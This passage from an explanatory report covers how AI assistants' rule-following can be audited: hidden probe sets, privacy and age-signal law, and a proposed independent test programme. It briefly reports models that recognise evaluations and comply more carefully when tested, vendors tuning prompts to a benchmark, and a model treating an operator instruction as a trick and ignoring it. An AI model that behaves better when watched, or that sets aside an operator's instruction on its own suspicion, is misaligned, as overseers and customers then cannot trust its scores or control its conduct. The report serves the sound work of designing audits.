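A vendor that trains on text from the internet may unintentionally train on published probes. The model can then learn the expected answers to those probes without getting better at following the rule. A tester can measure this effect by keeping a random share of the probes unpublished. Suppose the hospital writes 600 orders and publishes a random 300. A year later, a new model follows the rule in 97% of the published orders and 90% of the hidden ones. Because the split was random, the two halves should be about equally hard, and the 7-point gap is larger than chance would usually produce (the 95% interval is 3.1 to 10.9 points). The 90% is therefore the more reliable estimate of how often the model follows the rule.

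Vendors can also tune a system to a test without training on it. Suppose a vendor writes 20 versions of a system prompt, each of which makes the model follow a rule 90% of the time, and runs them all on the same 100 probes. By luck, the best version will typically score about 95%. If the vendor ships that version and advertises the score, it is reporting a real result, but customers will still see the model break the rule one time in ten. Testing that version on new probes would show the lower rate.

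A model can also behave differently when a probe looks like a test. In recent system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models, vendors have reported signs that some models recognise when they are being evaluated. If such a model follows a rule more carefully during a test, its score overstates how well it does so in ordinary use.

Artificial probes can also confuse results in milder ways. In one of OpenAI's tests, the system prompt told Claude Sonnet 4 to answer every wrong password with "Haha, nice try!" In its reasoning, the model treated that instruction as a possible trick, probably because the whole set-up looked suspicious. It ignored both the instruction and the attack that followed, so it kept the secret but broke the rule. An ordinary business's system prompt might not have caused the same reaction.

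### What the remedies cost

Outsiders can't check a secret test, so a flaw like the one in SpecEval's CPR case could mislead buyers for years. The test's holder should publish the written rule and a random sample of the cases, and let a second organisation read the rest.

Test cases also become less secret as they are used, because every probe sent to a hosted model passes through the vendor's servers. The tester can ask the vendor to promise not to keep the probes, as OpenAI and Anthropic would have done, or use the kind of sealed hardware that attestation relies on. Otherwise she has to assume the vendor has seen every case she has run.

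She can replace some cases each time, but new cases may be easier or harder than the old ones. If the hospital replaces a quarter of its 1,140 orders each round, it writes 285 new orders and can still compare the model's results on the 855 that stay. If the score drops only on the new orders, they may be harder, or the vendor may have tuned its model to the old ones. Running both sets on a second vendor's model helps show which is true, since harder orders should lower that model's score too.

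Tests that resemble ordinary use are the best way to handle models that detect when they are being tested, but they take the most work. The hospital's real orders would be ideal, but they contain patients' data, which staff would have to replace by hand. Most real orders also give a model no reason to name a diagnosis. If only one in 50 does, the hospital would have to go through about 57,000 orders to collect 1,140 useful cases. An easier check is to run the same 200 orders twice, once as isolated prompts and once within a realistic shift's worth of messages. If the model follows the rule less often in the realistic version, the hospital should base its decision on that version.

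### Safeguards that outsiders may not test

Some tests break a vendor's usage policy. Testing the 88 rules that Rhodes and Singer left out of their exam, for example, would have done so. A vendor can solve this by permitting the tests. Brundage and colleagues go further and recommend legal safe harbours for researchers who test in good faith and follow established practice.

Other tests break criminal law even if the vendor permits them. Kale, Portnoff and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe the clearest case, AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. Deliberately producing them is illegal in the United States, so researchers and developers can't test an image generator's safeguard by trying to get past it. Neither can the hotlines that receive reports of such images, although the hotlines may lawfully hold them. Law enforcement may run the test but often lacks the money or technical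 skill.

Developers therefore test harmless substitutes or skip the test. In one such substitute, Kale and colleagues trained image models on separate pictures of blond people and of people wearing glasses, and the models could then produce blond people wearing glasses. Because a model can combine two subjects that never appeared together in its training data, removing illegal images from that data may not be enough to prevent it from producing them. The experiment can't measure how often a particular vendor's safeguard would block the illegal combination. A public ranking of vendors on this safeguard would have to rely on substitutes like these or on inspections of each company's practices, such as whether it checks its training data against lists of known illegal images. Kale and colleagues want governments to let vetted institutions run secure, limited tests.

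### Handing data over, accepting it, acting on it, proving it

The law treats these as separate duties, and the woman's right to take her data with her covers only the first.

Article 20 of the GDPR lets users move their personal data to another company if the data is processed automatically on the basis of consent or a contract. It covers data that users provided, which European regulators read as including data observed from their use of a service, but not what the company inferred. It therefore covers "severe peanut allergy" if the user typed it, but not "anxious about eating out" if the assistant guessed it. Users can request a copy of the guess under Article 15, the right of access, but that article doesn't entitle them to have it sent to a rival. Article 20 requires a company to transfer data directly to another only where this is technically feasible.

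The Digital Markets Act goes further by requiring free, continuous, real-time portability, including for data that a person's activity generates. But this duty applies only to services that the European Commission has designated, so a chatbot's users benefit only if it is part of a designated service.

Neither law obliges the new vendor to take the data. Google, for example, excludes the European Economic Area from Gemini's import tool, according to its help page. If that is still so, a user in Paris has a legal right to export her chats from ChatGPT but can't use the tool to import them into Gemini.

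**Acting.** No general duty requires an assistant to take an allergy in imported data into account. If it suggests satay and she falls ill, she may be able to sue, but only after the harm. Her instruction about shops has slightly more legal support in Europe, because the GDPR restricts what companies may do with health data and often requires explicit consent. That limits the vendor's own use of the data, but it doesn't require the assistant to follow every sentence in her memory panel.

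The GDPR requires a company to be able to show that it follows the data protection rules, including that it obtained consent where it relies on consent. It doesn't require the company to show a user with an allergy that its assistant takes the allergy into account.

### One privacy signal, many websites

Websites have faced a simpler version of this problem for years. Global Privacy Control (GPC) is a browser setting that adds the line `Sec-GPC: 1` to each request, telling the site not to sell or share the visitor's data. According to *SoK* (2025), a survey of web tracking, every major browser adopted an earlier signal, Do Not Track, but it never had legal force. GPC has legal force in California, where a 2022 settlement between the state and the cosmetics retailer Sephora established that ignoring the signal breaks the state's privacy law. *Technical Report* (2025) counted four states that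 legally required businesses to respect GPC in November 2025. From 2027, California will also require every browser to include the setting, according to *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* (2026).

The GPC signal has one meaning and arrives intact every time, yet many sites have ignored it. *Two Steps Forward and One Step Back* (2023) examined the 25,000 most popular websites in November 2023. It found 2,987 that offered some way to opt out and 814 that honoured GPC. *Layered, Overlapping, and Inconsistent* (2025) found that only 64 of roughly 2,070 American banks (about 3%) respected the signal, although 60% of the banks' sites had marketing cookies. Many of the sites in these studies may have had no legal duty to respond, so the figures don't show how many broke the law.

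In the bank study, six sites displayed a message saying they honoured the signal, but the researchers' tool found no sign that they did. The researchers gave those sites the benefit of the doubt. A count of supporting sites can also mislead, because support alone doesn't show how much tracking stopped. *Can the GPC standard eliminate consent banners in the EU?* (2025) cites about 388,000 such sites in April 2026.

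*Intractable Cookie Crumbs* (2025) measured that with a paired test much like the one for peanut warnings. The researchers visited the same sites with GPC on and off and counted a persistent kind of tracking cookie. Turning GPC on cut the number by about 30% on average. Much of the tracking continued, though some of it may have been lawful.

Compliance is improving slowly, and three states have brought enforcement actions. The woman's instruction would be much harder to enforce because it is a sentence rather than a single digit, and companies can reasonably disagree about what a shop is. A standard signal for "ask me before sharing health details" would remove some of that ambiguity. But a law would probably have to require companies to honor it, as with GPC, and someone would still have to test whether assistants followed it.

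### California's age signal

Chatbots will soon receive a second signal directly. California's Digital Age Assurance Act (AB 1043) requires operating systems to request a user's age during device setup. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2026) explains that parents will be able to set this for a child. The device then sends apps its main user's age group: under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, or 18 and over.

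The law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027 (Alajaji, 2026, *New York and California Age Gating Rules Go Into Effect*), so nobody had measured compliance as of 5 December 2026. The state amended it in September, and the text published by CalMatters gives operating-system companies until 1 July 2027 to cover devices that people set up earlier. The digital-rights group EFF dropped its opposition to the amendment after legislators exempted open-source systems and abandoned a wider expansion, but it still regards the original law as a threat to anonymity, privacy and security.

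The act is more precise than any rule for user context about how a signal reaches a developer and who is responsible for acting on it. A developer must request the age signal when someone downloads and opens its app. Once the developer has the signal, the law treats it as knowing the user's age group, even if it deliberately ignores the information. It must rely on the signal unless it has clear and convincing information that the age is wrong. The Attorney General can seek up to $2,500 per affected child for a negligent violation and up to $7,500 for an intentional one.

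Other laws determine what an app must do for a child. For chatbots, the main one is Adam's Law, which California enacted in September 2026. Eichen and Leong (2026) report in *Adam's Law* that companies offering companion chatbots must determine every user's age or apply the protections for children to everyone. The law defines companion chatbots broadly, so it will probably cover some general-purpose assistants. Most duties begin on 1 July 2027, including the duty to switch off lasting memory by default for children. A 14-year-old with a peanut allergy might therefore have to mention it in every conversation until someone changes the setting. A tester would have to count that as a working safeguard, not a memory failure.

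Adam's Law also comes closest to requiring companies to prove that their safeguards work. Companies must undergo independent child-safety audits, and the lead auditor must certify the results under penalty of perjury. The California State Senate said in a press release that the findings would go to the Attorney General. But according to CalMatters' summary of the enacted law, the Attorney General may request a report only for cause and must keep it confidential. Parents comparing chatbots may therefore never see the audits.

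A tester could check the age signal by setting up four devices that differ only in age group and running the same conversations on each. She should test in a browser as well as the app, because Eichen and Leong expect companies to need other ways of establishing age in browsers.

### A test programme for the allergy and the shop rule

No law requires vendors to prove that they account for the woman's allergy or follow her instruction, so a consumer organisation would have to run the test for her.

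A panel of people with allergies writes the rule with the organisation's staff. The woman's wording is too vague for a public test, so the panel might write: "Do not give a health detail, including an allergy, to any business that sells goods or meals until the user has agreed to that disclosure." This version covers pharmacies and restaurants that deliver. The panel writes a separate rule for the allergy, requiring the assistant to either leave out foods that usually contain peanuts or warn about them. Vendors can point out unclear wording before the panel freezes both rules, but they have no vote. Each user can then compare the published rules with what she wants.

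A university or testing laboratory that takes no money from vendors writes the cases and keeps most of them secret. A second laboratory checks them for mistakes. For the allergy, if an assistant fails at most one of 473 food requests, testers can rule out a failure rate of 1% or more with 95% confidence. An assistant with a true failure rate of 0.1% would pass this test about 92% of the time. It would pass only 74% of the time under the stricter standard of no failures in 299 requests, so the longer test is fairer to a good assistant.

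The laboratory loads the allergy and the instruction into test accounts with each vendor's import tool, or types them in if the vendor has no such tool. It then checks the memory panel and records any missing item as having failed to arrive. Control accounts get a note about glasses instead, as in the paired test.

To test the instruction, the laboratory runs realistic shop websites on its own servers and asks the assistant to place orders. The servers record everything the assistant submits, so the test doesn't rely on the assistant's account of what it did. The laboratory also counts the needless questions the assistant asks.

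**What vendors disclose.** For each test account, the organisation asks the vendor which exact model the account used, when memory, filters or system prompts changed, and whether the account was part of an experiment. After a failure, it asks whether the allergy or instruction had reached the model. It also asks whether the vendor keeps test conversations or trains on them. The organisation can't force vendors to answer, so it publishes unanswered questions beside the vendor's result.

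The hospital has more power because it is a paying customer. It can write these disclosures and permission to test into its contract, and it can keep its own hidden orders. Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments make audits a condition of public purchasing, especially in health and defence.

**When retesting happens.** Each result expires after three months, or sooner if the vendor changes the model or memory system or the small daily test detects drift. Brundage and colleagues likewise want audit findings to lapse automatically when the assumptions behind the findings no longer hold. The laboratory replaces a quarter of the test cases in each round of testing.

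**How a vendor disputes a result.** The vendor gets the failed conversations ten working days before publication. It can argue that the judge misread an answer, that a case falls outside the written rule, or that the laboratory set up an account wrongly. Grading errors affected one of the jailbreak tests in the 2025 exercise, where Claude appeared to do worse than o3 until OpenAI allowed for its automatic grader's mistakes.

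Two reviewers who don't know which vendor is involved decide each dispute. If they reject a case, the laboratory removes it from every vendor's results. The laboratory reruns a case only if the account was faulty, because a user could have met the first failure even if the second try passes. A case no longer belongs in the hidden set once the vendor has seen it. The organisation publishes the results on the planned date with the vendor's reply attached, so a vendor can correct a mistake but can't delay a bad result by disputing it.
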